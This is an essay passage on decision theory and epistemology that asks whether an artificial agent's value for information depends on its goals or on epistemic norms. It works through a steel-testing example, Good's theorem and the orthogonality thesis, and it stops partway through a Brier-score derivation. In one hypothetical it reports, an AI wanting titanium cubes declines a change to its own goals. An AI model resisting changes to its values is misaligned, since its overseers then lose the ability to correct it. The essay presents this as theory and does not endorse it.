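# Whether an artificial agent's value of reducing uncertainty is fixed by its goals or by epistemic norms

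## What it means for an agent to value certainty

An agent that has to act without knowing all the relevant facts can often find out more first, though this takes time, money or effort. How much the extra information is worth is a question in both decision theory, the study of rational choice, and epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Decision theorists have mostly treated information as an aid to choosing well. Many epistemologists hold that beliefs should be judged by their own standards, and some have recently argued that gathering evidence should be too. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) brings the two literatures together and traces the standard account of what evidence is worth to a decision-maker back to a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

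The question arises for people and firms too, but the makers of artificial agents might give them goals that no person has, in which case human curiosity is a poor guide to how much they will want to know. Armstrong (2012), in *General purpose intelligence*, describes an artificial intelligence as an algorithm, running on some device, that shows an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations. He uses an informal test for goals, under which an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that test, a machine that ends up with sound bolts whether it starts from good steel, poor steel or an empty store has sound bolts among its goals.

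### Goals, beliefs and a batch of steel

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of terminal goals, and making plastic, which people do because plastic is useful, as an example of an instrumental one. On this account, an instrumental goal in a well-functioning mind lasts only as long as it stays useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates this with a shopper who pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The shopper no longer has a reason to want the keys, the car or the drive, and would have no reason to want to know the supermarket's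 opening hours either. If the shopper still wanted to know them, with no other errand in mind, that would be a sign of wanting the knowledge for itself.

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the agent's terminal goals. For an agent that cares only about sound bolts, an outcome with more of them gets a higher number, and the colour of the factory makes no difference.

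Beliefs come in degrees as well. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, as a probability between 0 and 1: someone who is 65% sure of rain has credence 0.65 in rain. Pettigrew assumes, as most people working in this tradition do, that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, so that its credences in "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1. A prior is the set of credences an agent has before it sees a given piece of evidence, such as a person's confidence in rain before looking at the forecast. On the usual Bayesian rule, called conditionalization, the agent's new credence in a claim X after learning E is its old credence in X on the supposition that E is true:

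C(X | E) = C(X and E) / C(E), provided C(E) is above 0.

A person who learns that the forecast is dry should be as confident of rain as they previously were on the supposition of a dry forecast.

One example will serve for the rest of the discussion. An agent has a single terminal goal, sound bolts, and a batch of steel to make them from. Its credence that the batch is sound is 0.8, on the strength of the supplier's record, and nobody has tested this batch. The agent can use the steel or scrap it, with these utilities:

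| | Batch is sound | Batch is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | 100 | −150 |
| Scrap it | 0 | 0 |

The agent weights each utility by its credence in the state that would produce it, then adds up the results for each option. Using the batch has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−150) = 50, and scrapping it has an expected utility of 0, so the agent uses the steel. It would do so at any credence above 0.6, the value of p at which 100p − 150(1 − p) equals zero.

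Entropy, from information theory, measures the uncertainty of a set of credences in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over every credence p in the set. With two possibilities, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when each has a credence of 0.5, and it is 0 when either has a credence of 1. This agent's credences of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 0.72 bits.

The word "certainty" can be misleading because low entropy, accurate belief and good information are different things. An agent with credence 0.99 that the batch is sound has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but it is badly wrong if the batch is flawed. An agent could reach zero entropy without any test by setting its credence to 1. A laboratory result that lowered its credence from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise its entropy to one bit, though the agent would have learned something. The dispute is about certainty that comes from evidence, since hardly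 anyone thinks certainty is worth having regardless of its source. An agent values certainty from evidence to the extent that it would give up other things to get it, which in the example is the amount of utility it would give up to have the steel tested before deciding.

Each of these two sides of an agent has its own notion of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends, as the agent does when it uses the steel at credence 0.8. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in ways that make them accurate. If the agent saw the steel fail a reliable test but kept its credence at 0.8 because sound steel would be convenient, it would be epistemically irrational, even if it then acted sensibly on that credence. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers have argued that instrumental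 rationality is the whole of practical rationality, or rationality in action. If they are right, and if sending a sample to a laboratory is an action like any other, then a duty to inquire that did not depend on the agent's ends would have to come from outside practical rationality.

### What to believe, whether to look, and what to look into

Saying that an agent "cares about the truth" may mean that it believes what its evidence supports, makes an effort to get more evidence, or takes an interest in the right subjects. An agent can do one of these well and the others badly. For example, a careful auditor may have no curiosity, and many curious people believe things too easily.

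Epistemologists have traditionally asked what to believe given the evidence. In this case, they would ask what the agent's credence should be, given its prior of 0.8 and the new laboratory report. Conditionalization is one answer, and it does not refer to bolts. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, draws on David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to make the similar point that one can find out whether the sun is shining without settling whether one ought to go outside.

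Whether to gather more evidence is a question about what to do. A test takes time and uses up steel, and two agents with identical credences could reasonably choose differently if one had an order to fill by noon. According to Pettigrew, epistemologists have usually considered the norms here practical and not studied them. Recent writers on inquiry dispute that. Pettigrew thinks the Bayesian approach is well placed to help, partly because inquiring is a choice and Bayesians already have theories of choice.

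An agent also has to choose which question to investigate. It could spend an hour testing the steel, checking the bolt-cutting machine, or counting the pebbles in the yard. Once it has chosen a question, it still has to choose a method. In Pettigrew's example, someone who wants to know about the weather can look out of the window or watch the forecast on television, and each shows something that the other misses. Pettigrew also discusses a related question from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner about how people should direct their attention.

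Pettigrew's formal framework has a separate piece for each of these. An *updating plan* specifies how the agent's credences will respond to each thing it might learn, which covers what to believe. An *evidence function* represents an episode of inquiry by assigning to each possible state of the world the strongest proposition the agent would learn in that state. For a perfect test of the steel, it assigns "the batch is sound" to the state in which the batch is sound and "the batch is flawed" to the state in which it is flawed. Choosing what to look into means choosing among evidence functions. Declining to look is the limiting case, in which the agent learns only a tautology (a statement that is true in every state), whichever state it is in. An agent could follow a faultless updating plan without ever ordering a test, so a theory of how to respond to evidence does not by itself determine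 how much evidence to get.

### Two senses of "fixed"

The claim that an agent's goals fix how much it values information can be descriptive or normative. On the descriptive reading, an agent of a given design will seek information to the degree that its goals give it a use for information. On the normative reading, the agent *ought* to seek information to that degree. The claim that epistemic norms fix this value is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that any capable agent will come to follow such norms, or that any agent that does not follow them is making a mistake.

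Much of the writing on artificial agents is descriptive. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal ("final" is his word for terminal). Arbital's entry on the thesis states explicitly that the thesis describes which agents could exist, not how things ought to be. The entry adds that, for at least some designs, an agent could do science effectively without having science as a terminal value, which is also a claim about possible machines. A philosopher could accept that claim and still think that such a machine would have some obligation to the truth.

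The descriptive question also depends heavily on the agent's design. Armstrong points out that in the textbook picture of a rational agent, the utility function is separate from the machinery that works out which actions maximize it, so a designer could replace one utility function with another. He adds that many possible designs, including neural networks, are not built this way, and neither are people. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry last revised in 2014, similarly warns that the concept of a terminal value does not usefully apply to every AI. For systems that don't fit the textbook picture, there may be no precise answer to what their goals are, and finding out what they will in fact value depends partly on experiment.

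The two senses are easiest to confuse when knowledge is itself a terminal goal. Bostrom notes that formal models of the value of information typically assume that knowledge has no final value, an assumption he says is often false of real agents. In the comments under Armstrong's paper, one reader insisted that rationality is only ever a means to a more important goal. Another disagreed, and thought designers could build agents that value rationality for itself: "Agents will do what they are built to do." Even if they could, such a machine would seek accurate beliefs because having them was one of its goals, and a designer who removed that goal would remove the motive. An epistemic norm, as the term is used here, is a standard for beliefs or inquiry that is meant to hold whatever the agent's practical goals are. If there are such norms, they still apply to the redesigned machine, whether or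 not anything in its workings responds to them.

Suppose the makers of the bolt agent gave it a small reward for every test it completed. It would then test steel it had already decided to scrap. An engineer could predict this from the design, but whether the agent should run those tests is a separate question. Someone who thinks the answer depends on the agent's goals may well say yes, given the goals it now has, while someone who believes in epistemic norms would want to know whether the tests improved its beliefs about anything worth having beliefs about.

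The two senses are not entirely independent, though. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because they have instrumental reasons to do so. This prediction about behaviour rests on a claim about reasons, and it follows only if capable agents tend to do what they have reason to do. Anyone who uses a theorem about ideal agents to predict how real machines will behave needs the same assumption.

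### Three positions

The value to an agent of reducing its uncertainty depends entirely on its terminal goals. Information is worth the expected utility of choosing after learning it, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. An agent that wants sound bolts has reason to test the steel only so far as a test would help it get them. If an agent wants knowledge for its own sake, that is another of its terminal goals.

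**Epistemic norms set the value of information.** Any agent that has beliefs should hold accurate and well-tested ones, and evidence is valuable because it is expected to bring credences closer to the truth, as measured by a scoring rule for accuracy. The bolt agent therefore has some reason to find out whether the steel is sound, even if it will never make a bolt from that steel.

Epistemic norms determine what an agent should believe given its evidence, while its goals determine whether it should gather more evidence and about what. The bolt agent must revise its credence of 0.8 after a failed test, but it does nothing wrong by leaving the steel untested if a test would not serve its goal.

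## The view that goals set the value of information

If information matters to an agent only because of what it will do with it, the agent can put a figure on how much it matters. It starts from the expected utility of the best option it has now. Then it considers each result a test might give, finds the best option after that result, and averages the expected utilities of those options, weighting each by its credence that the result will come up. The test is worth this average minus the figure it started from. In symbols, with C for the agent's credences, u for its utility function, a for an option, s for a state of the world and e for a test result:

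value of information = Σₑ C(e) × maxₐ Σₛ C(s | e) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ C(s) u(a, s)

Here Σ means adding up over all the results or states, and maxₐ stands for the highest figure that any available option reaches.

### What the steel test is worth

Without a test, the bolt agent uses the steel and expects 50. Suppose a laboratory offers a test that is always right. The agent has credence 0.8 that the laboratory will find the steel sound, in which case it will use the steel and get 100, and credence 0.2 that the laboratory will find a flaw, in which case it will scrap the steel and get 0. With the test it therefore expects 80, so the test is worth 30. The gain comes entirely from the one case in five where the agent would otherwise have made bad bolts and lost 150.

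Most tests make mistakes. If the test is right 90% of the time, whether the steel is sound or flawed, a reading of "sound" raises the agent's credence to 0.97 and a reading of "flawed" lowers it to 0.31. The agent needs a credence above 0.6 to use the steel, so it will do as the reading suggests. Four things can happen:

| State and reading | Credence | Utility without the test | Utility with the test |
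|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steel, reads "sound" | 0.72 | 100 | 100 |
| Sound steel, reads "flawed" | 0.08 | 100 | 0 |
| Flawed steel, reads "flawed" | 0.18 | −150 | 0 |
| Flawed steel, reads "sound" | 0.02 | −150 | −150 |

Weighted by the credences, the average outcome is 50 without the test and 69 with it, so the test is worth 19. In the second row the test does harm, because the agent throws away good steel. The agent expects to lose 8 that way and to save 27 in the third row.

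A test that was right only 70% of the time would give this agent some information about the steel but would be worth nothing to it. A "flawed" reading would lower the agent's credence to 0.63, which is still above 0.6, so it would use the steel whatever the reading.

A second agent has the same credences about the same steel, but its owner pays it per tonne of bolts shipped, sound or not, and it cares only about the pay. Using the batch brings it 100 in either state. It expects 100 with or without a test, so it values even the perfect test at 0. The two agents agree about every fact and about what each reading would show, and differ only in their utility functions. On the view that goals set the value of information, there is no further standard by which the second agent undervalues the test.

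The figures so far ignore what a test costs. Pettigrew subtracts the cost, and notes that this works even if the cost varies between states of the world. If the perfect test costs 25 units and the 90% test costs 5, their net values are 5 and 14, so the agent should order the less accurate one. It should also compare both tests with whatever else it could do in the time. If it could spend the hour on a repair worth 20 units, it should make the repair and use the steel untested.

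The value of information depends on the agent's credences as well as its goals. For the first agent, a perfect test is worth 1.5 if it is 99% sure the steel is sound, 30 at 80%, 60 at 60% and 50 at 50%. The value peaks at 60%, where using the steel and scrapping it have equal expected value, although the agent's uncertainty is greatest at 50%. The test is worth nothing to an agent with a credence of 1 that the steel is sound, and the formula provides no way to identify that credence as a mistake. So goals set the value of information only given the agent's credences, and where its priors should come from is a separate question.

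### Why free information is never a bad bet

None of these tests had a negative value before costs. Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, states that under certain conditions, taking free information before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility.

True evidence can still mislead. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone knows that the weather is sunny, windy or rainy and thinks each equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so the person plans to stay in. They then learn, correctly, that it is not raining, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got indoors. The theorem only rules out expecting, before looking, that looking will make things worse. In this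 example, the person expects about 9.3 if they first find out whether it is raining and 8 if they don't.

The proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out in a few lines, and the steel example is enough to follow it. Begin by splitting each option's expected utility according to the test result. Write g(a, e) for the part of option a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is e:

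g(a, e) = Σₛ C(s) C(e | s) u(a, s)

For the test that is right 90% of the time, the parts are these:

| | Reads "sound" | Reads "flawed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | 69 | −19 | 50 |
| Scrap it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in the column | 69 | 0 | 69 |

An agent that does not test has to choose one row and take everything in it. The best it can do is the row with the highest total, which is 50. An agent that tests first can choose a row separately for each column. Whatever row it would have chosen without the test, the best figure in each column is at least as high as that row's figure in the same column. Adding up the columns gives

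Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing without the test. The left-hand side is the expected utility of choosing with it, because C(s) C(e | s) equals C(e) C(s | e) by Bayes' theorem, so the left-hand side equals the first term of the value-of-information formula. The left-hand side is at least as large as the right because it lets the agent make the best choice for each test result instead of one choice for all of them. The two sides are equal when one row is best in every column, as it is for the agent paid per tonne.

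Pettigrew also gives an argument without algebra, based on a principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republicans would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to the decision to look. Whatever the agent learns, it will then think its new choice at least as good as the one it would have made in ignorance. Since it will be glad to have looked, or at worst indifferent, in every case, it should be willing to look now.

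### The conditions

Besides free information, the proof requires that what the agent learns is true and that exactly one of the possible results is true in each state of the world. The agent must also maximize expected utility as Savage's theory describes, where the agent's options have no influence on which state is actual.

Gathering the information must also leave the rest of the decision unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. For the same reason, a laboratory that had to melt down the whole batch to test it would be no use to the bolt agent.

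Skyrms also points out that the agent must trust its future self. It must be certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best option by its new credences. A prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of every result has no reason to want results. Neither does a compulsive loser, who forms the right beliefs but always picks the worst option. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the Bayesian lore that apparent exceptions to the theorem all hide some cost of learning. But agents that follow certain other rules of choice would pay to avoid information even when it had no cost.

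Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem covers only one decision to gather information before one choice, so it does not justify a policy of always gathering more. Skyrms imagines a world in which more free information is always available and the agent can always put off its choice. An agent that accepted every free offer there would never act. The bolt agent, for example, would test the same steel forever and make no bolts. The agent therefore has to judge a whole policy of inquiry by what the policy will achieve, including the possibility that the inquiry never ends.

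### A question about belief with an answer about action

Philosophers first wanted the theorem to explain why people should use more evidence. In 1957 A. J. Ayer raised this problem for the theory that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. His example, described in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), was a bet on a racehorse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact together with everything else the bettor knows. On the logical theory both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence.

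C. D. Broad had asked much the same question in 1914, and John Maynard Keynes asked it again in 1921, calling it "highly perplexing". Good replied to Ayer in a three-page note in 1967, arguing that a rational agent expects to do at least as well by acting on more evidence. Since Ayer had asked about evidence that people already have, Good added that they could treat their existing knowledge as a record and consulting it as one more free observation. Graves (1989) restated the argument to explicitly cover evidence that an agent does not yet have but could acquire at negligible cost, which is the case that matters for inquiry.

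The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of Good's result in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished until long after his death. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey (1990) plots the expected utility of an agent's best choice against its credence in some claim. The curve bends upwards, so a straight line between any two points on it passes above the curve in between. Gathering evidence moves the agent's expected utility from a point on the curve to a point on such a line. In the steel example, the 90% test will move the agent's credence either to 0.31, where its best choice is worth 0, or to 0.97, where its best choice is worth about 93. At the agent's present credence of 0.8, the line joining those two points is at 69 and the curve is at 50, so the test is worth 19.

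Ramsey assumed an agent that could adjust its actions by small degrees. For such an agent the curve has no straight stretches, and any evidence that bears on the claim has some value. The bolt agent can only use the steel or scrap it, so a test that is right 70% of the time is worthless to it. If it could also choose what load to certify the bolts for, it might lower the rating a little after a bad reading, and the same test would have some value. So even with the same goal, how much an agent gains from information depends partly on how many ways it can act on that information.

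Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains the first published proof. Her argument concerns a long series of bets. In Torsell's illustration, a bettor bets on coins from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%, and the average chance of heads across the bag is 0.5. A bettor who sees each coin's colour before choosing a bet can always make the bet that an uninformed bettor would make, and will choose differently only when another bet has a better expectation. Savage proved the theorem again in 1954 within his general theory of rational choice.

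This history gives some support to the view that goals set the value of information. A rule very like "Base your beliefs on as much evidence as you can get" can be derived from nothing more than wanting to get what one wants, even though the rule looks as if it applies to believers whatever their goals. Hosiasson recognized that her derivation was of this kind, and wrote that her answer could count as epistemological "only from a pragmatistic point of view".

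However, the derivation supports only a weaker claim than the rule. According to Pettigrew, the theorem shows that taking free evidence is always rational, but that it is required only if the agent thinks the evidence might make its present choice look worse than some alternative. The agent paid per tonne may therefore read the free laboratory report or leave it unopened. Anyone who thinks this agent ought to read the report, or that Ayer's racegoer ought to use all the evidence even if he never places a bet, needs a different argument.

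### Doing science without loving it

The utility function in the formula can be about anything. The formula applies to an agent that wants sound bolts and to one with a goal that no person has ever had. The orthogonality thesis concerns whether a highly intelligent agent could have such a goal.

Arbital distinguishes two strengths of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be strange or defective in other ways, and that designing it is no harder than working out how to achieve the goal. The entry supports this with a thought experiment in which rich aliens offer humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that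 wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, with the same answers. The thesis does not cover contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and it does not imply that every agent design can have every goal.

Orthogonality alone does not determine how much such an agent would want to know. One objection is that a paperclip maximizer would be a poor scientist, because it would study paperclips, ignore electromagnetism, and fall behind agents with broader curiosity. Arbital replies that anyone who says the agent would do better to study electromagnetism is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If the critic can see that physics will help make paperclips, an agent at least as good at judging such things can see it too, and will study physics for that reason.

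This reply to the critic seems right, though it depends on the agent being good at judging what will be useful. A weaker system might well ignore electromagnetism and do worse as a result. That would be a failure of competence, which designers could make up for by improving the system's judgement or by making it value physics for its own sake. The argument establishes that a sufficiently capable agent would not need to value science for its own sake, but whether designers can produce such an agent without rewarding curiosity along the way is a matter for experiment.

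Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the same idea in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They respond to the hope that any superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would come to share human feelings because those feelings are useful. Curiosity is a good test of that hope because every agent needs to find things out. They argue that an agent needs to investigate what is worth investigating, and that it can do this by estimating the value of information, whether or not it enjoys the process. They grant that a superintelligence would give itself delight in discovery if the only alternative were complete indifference to the unknown, but they think it has this other option.

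They also doubt that human curiosity is a very good guide to what is worth knowing. It evolved long before science existed, and it often leads people away from what is worth knowing. People were long satisfied with the explanation that lightning was Thor's anger, and students who learn how lightning actually works often find the mathematics dull, although it is much more useful. An agent that calculated what was worth knowing could take an interest in the mathematics as soon as it became useful.

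Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that lacks curiosity, wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and has the option of becoming curious. It might correctly predict that, after the change, it would enjoy learning and would not want to change back. But it would also predict that it would spend resources on enjoyment that could have gone into cubes, so it would decline. They compare the offer to a drug that makes people love opening car doors. People open car doors to get into cars, and a passion for opening them would add nothing to the trip and might delay it. An AI that began with a drive towards novelty might replace it with a more efficient calculation if it had the chance.

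Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most likely outcome, but not a guaranteed one. They allow that large language models may, as people did, come to want something for its own sake that was at first only useful.

### When to stop looking

Often an agent can only find out how good an option is by trying it, which means not doing something else. Decision theorists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. In the simplified textbook version that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, an agent faces several levers that deliver rewards and has too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of them, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then keep pulling one lever until time runs out.

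The bolt factory example shows how the goal and the time left determine how much the agent explores. The machine makes 50 sound bolts an hour on its usual setting. The agent has never tried a second setting, and has credence 0.3 that it would make 80 an hour and 0.7 that it would make only 20. An hour's trial has an expected output of 38 bolts, 12 fewer than the usual setting. If the second setting turns out to be better, the agent gains 30 bolts in every remaining hour, so the expected gain is 9 bolts for each hour left after the trial. With two hours to go before the factory closes, the trial is not worth it, since the agent would give up 12 bolts to gain 9. With three hours to go, the expected gain is 18, and with a hundred hours it is 891. The agent is equally uncertain about the setting in all three cases.

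Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by how tasty it is. It cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. If it had a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them on experiments in its first million years, never making the same cheesecake twice. It would skip options that could not be the best, such as sugar cubes, and investigate any technology that had the slightest chance of helping. Once the expected gain from another experiment became negligible, it would switch all at once to the best recipe it had found and make only that one forever.

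A human observer would find the second phase unbearably dull. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent would be making no mistake, because nothing in its preferences penalizes boredom. They offer the case as a simplified example and do not expect a real AI to want cheesecake. It shows that even a narrow goal can call for a great deal of inquiry, since this agent would do more research than humans have done in all of history. The goals view also implies that the agent would have no reason to pursue the countless questions still open at the switch, because it would have no further use for the answers.

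### Knowledge whose use nobody foresaw

The formula at the start of this section seems to need a list of the possible answers and what the agent would do with each. People have gained much useful knowledge without such a list. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who notices an odd-looking patch of dirt, has no reason to think it important, digs anyway out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. An agent that investigated only when it could say what it stood to gain would not have found the treasure.

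They reply that people's curiosity reflects what tended to be worth investigating in the past. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes a person very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them a little curious, and finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning doesn't make them curious at all. An agent could learn explicitly what tends to be worth investigating. It could form the concept of information that turns out to be valuable for unforeseen reasons, estimate how often various kinds of inquiry produce it, and adopt a policy of always investigating squawks and of digging up odd patches when digging is easy. In a footnote they add that the textbook definition of the value of information sums over specific answers and benefits, but that an agent with the general concept could use broader estimates of how likely some information is to be useful later.

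Suppose the bolt agent has investigated 200 unexplained noises, stains and instrument readings around the factory. Each investigation used resources worth 1 unit, and four of them led to improvements worth 100 units apiece, so the average return was 2 units. The agent therefore has a reason to investigate the next oddity, even if it has no idea what it will find. If all four improvements came from noises, it has a reason to investigate noises more readily than stains.

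Some formal results in decision theory support this reply. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds when the agent does not know which decision the information will help with, provided that it assigns credences to the decisions it might face and, on facing one, also takes into account what it learns from facing that one. Skyrms shows that the agent need not be able to list the possible results either. It may expect a result it cannot foresee, or may only be going to sit and think. It is enough that the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning. This means, for example, that its credence now in any claim, supposing that it will end up 70% sure of the claim, is 70%. Ulysses did not regard the sirens' song as learning, because he expected it to convince him that the rocks were safe but did not think his being convinced would be evidence that they were.

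These results show that the theory can cover at least some unforeseen uses of information, but they don't determine how many resources an agent should put into an investigation. To decide that, the agent needs to estimate how much investigations of that kind tend to yield, and its estimate may be very inaccurate if the yield comes from rare, enormous successes. Suppose each investigation uses 1 unit of resources, and one oddity in 10,000 leads to a discovery worth 50,000 units. Investigating an oddity then yields 5 units on average, five times what it uses. Yet after investigating 200 oddities, an agent would have a 98% chance of having found nothing, and if it then went only by its own record, it would give up. Whether it continues depends on how likely it initially thought such discoveries were.

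Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer here as well. A superintelligence could look beyond its own record and study the whole of human history for cases in which curiosity proved useful, and they expect it to generalize from far fewer examples than natural selection needed. That helps to the extent that future discoveries resemble past ones. In a field nobody has explored, the agent has no record to study and must rely on its priors or on an analogy that may not hold.

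So their reply refutes the claim that no calculation could ever tell an agent to dig. It gives much less reason to think that a particular agent, with limited experience and computing power, would dig about as much as it should. A crude liking for novelty might serve such an agent better than a bad estimate. An agent that did follow the policy they describe would often look curious, because it would explore its surroundings, follow up small anomalies and set time aside for questions that seemed unimportant. But in the factory's last week, when any discovery would come too late to be useful, it would ignore the stains on the floor.

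## The view that epistemic norms set the value of information

If epistemic norms set the value of information, an agent that chooses not to find out what caused the stains on the factory floor may be failing at something, even if any discovery would come too late to serve its goals. Defenders of this view must show that some standards for belief do not depend on an agent's goals, and that those standards give the agent a reason to gather evidence as well as a reason to respond properly to the evidence it already has.

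### The shipowner and the television series

The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford gave the best-known argument for a duty to have evidence in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea and suspects that he ought to have it overhauled first. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling that it has come home safely from many voyages. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the shipowner was guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had made the crossing. He concluded that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

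The case supports the epistemic view less than it first appears to. Lives depended on the shipowner's belief, so he had a moral reason to inspect the ship whether or not there are separate norms for belief. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) refers to Clifford when arguing that moral aims alone would give people plenty of use for well-founded beliefs. Moreover, Clifford's rule only forbids belief without enough evidence, so the shipowner could have obeyed it by giving up his belief instead of inspecting the ship. The bolt agent arguably obeys the rule already, since its credence of 0.8 is the one the supplier's record supports.

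Separating epistemic norms from practical ones requires a case in which a true belief benefits nobody. The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered such cases in 2003, arguing against the idea that epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality applied to goals such as believing truths. In the version that Willoughby discusses, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite television series and plans to watch the repeat that evening. He badly wants not to know whether a certain character dies. A colleague who assumes he has seen the episode shouts to him that she had always said the character would die. Believing her seems to serve none of Max's goals, and it frustrates one of them. Willoughby allows that most philosophers still judge that Max has a reason to believe her. If they are right, evidence gives people reasons to believe things even when they would rather not believe them.

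In the same case, few people would criticize Max if he had seen his colleague coming and covered his ears. Once he has heard her, the evidence bears on what he should believe, but nothing in the case suggests that he should have looked for it. Kelly's argument therefore supports norms for responding to evidence, but a defender of the epistemic view needs a further argument to establish the value of acquiring it.

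### An instrumentalist reply

Willoughby argues that even the norms for belief depend on an agent's goals. He compares them with reasons to be healthy. Some people want health for its own sake, but it also helps with careers, relationships and sports, so almost everyone has a reason to take walks, even on days when they don't feel like it. He calls health an *embedded goal*, meaning one that promotes a wide variety of an agent's other goals, and he thinks believing in line with one's evidence is another. Accurate beliefs help with nearly everything people do, and a belief that is useless today may become useful tomorrow, for example if a quiz show offers a million dollars for naming the state beverage of Delaware. People who habitually ignore evidence may be unable to stop when it matters, and others will not trust them. Max also has goals that give him a reason to follow his evidence. If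 he insisted that the character was alive, his colleague would feel distrusted and might lose respect for him.

Critics can reply by imagining a Max whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max would have no epistemic reasons at all, and argues that people who judge otherwise are mistaken. He says that the rule that evidence always gives reasons works for almost every real agent, so people apply it to a very strange case without checking whether it holds there, a mistake that does no harm outside philosophy. He also objects that his opponents rely on a coincidence, in which people learned to value epistemic norms because the norms are useful, and the norms then turned out to have a second, unrelated kind of value.

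The charge of coincidence is weaker than it looks. People presumably learned to count because counting was useful, but that does not show that arithmetic holds only for those who have something to count. Willoughby's distrust of judgements about a creature with one bizarre goal is better justified, because nobody has ever encountered such a creature.

Like the stripped-down Max, the bolt agent has a single terminal goal, but to make sound bolts it has to find steel, predict how its machine will behave and deal with suppliers. Accurate beliefs help with all of these, so it probably has Willoughby's embedded goal, and with it a general reason to believe what its evidence supports. That reason does not extend easily to gathering evidence. Part of Willoughby's case is that conforming to the norms usually takes almost no effort, since believing what one sees is easier than denying it. Testing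 steel does take resources, and the value-of-information formula already determines whether the test is worth them for this agent.

### A measure of accuracy

Unlike Clifford and Kelly, accuracy-first epistemology gives the epistemic view a quantity that evidence could increase. Its proponents try to explain the norms for credences by asking how an agent should pursue accuracy, which they treat as the basic epistemic value. Pettigrew, who has written much of the literature on this approach, starts from the idea that people use credences to represent the world as well as to guide their choices. Credences can represent the world well or badly even when no choice depends on them.

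The usual measure is the Brier score. Take each proposition in which the agent has a credence, and find the difference between that credence and the ideal one, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Square the differences, average them, and subtract the average from 1. For an agent with credences C in n propositions, the score in a state of the world w is

Brier(C, w) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_X (C(X) − V_w(X))²

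where V_w(X) is 1 if X is true in w and 0 if it is false. A higher score means greater accuracy. In the steel example it is simpler to follow the squared error for the one claim that the batch is sound, where lower is better. At credence 0.8 the error is 0.04 if the batch is sound and 0.64 if it is flawed. The agent therefore expects an error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The squaring may look arbitrary, but it does important work. Suppose the agent considers changing its credence to some other number x without running any test. By its present lights, the expected squared error of x is

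0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)²

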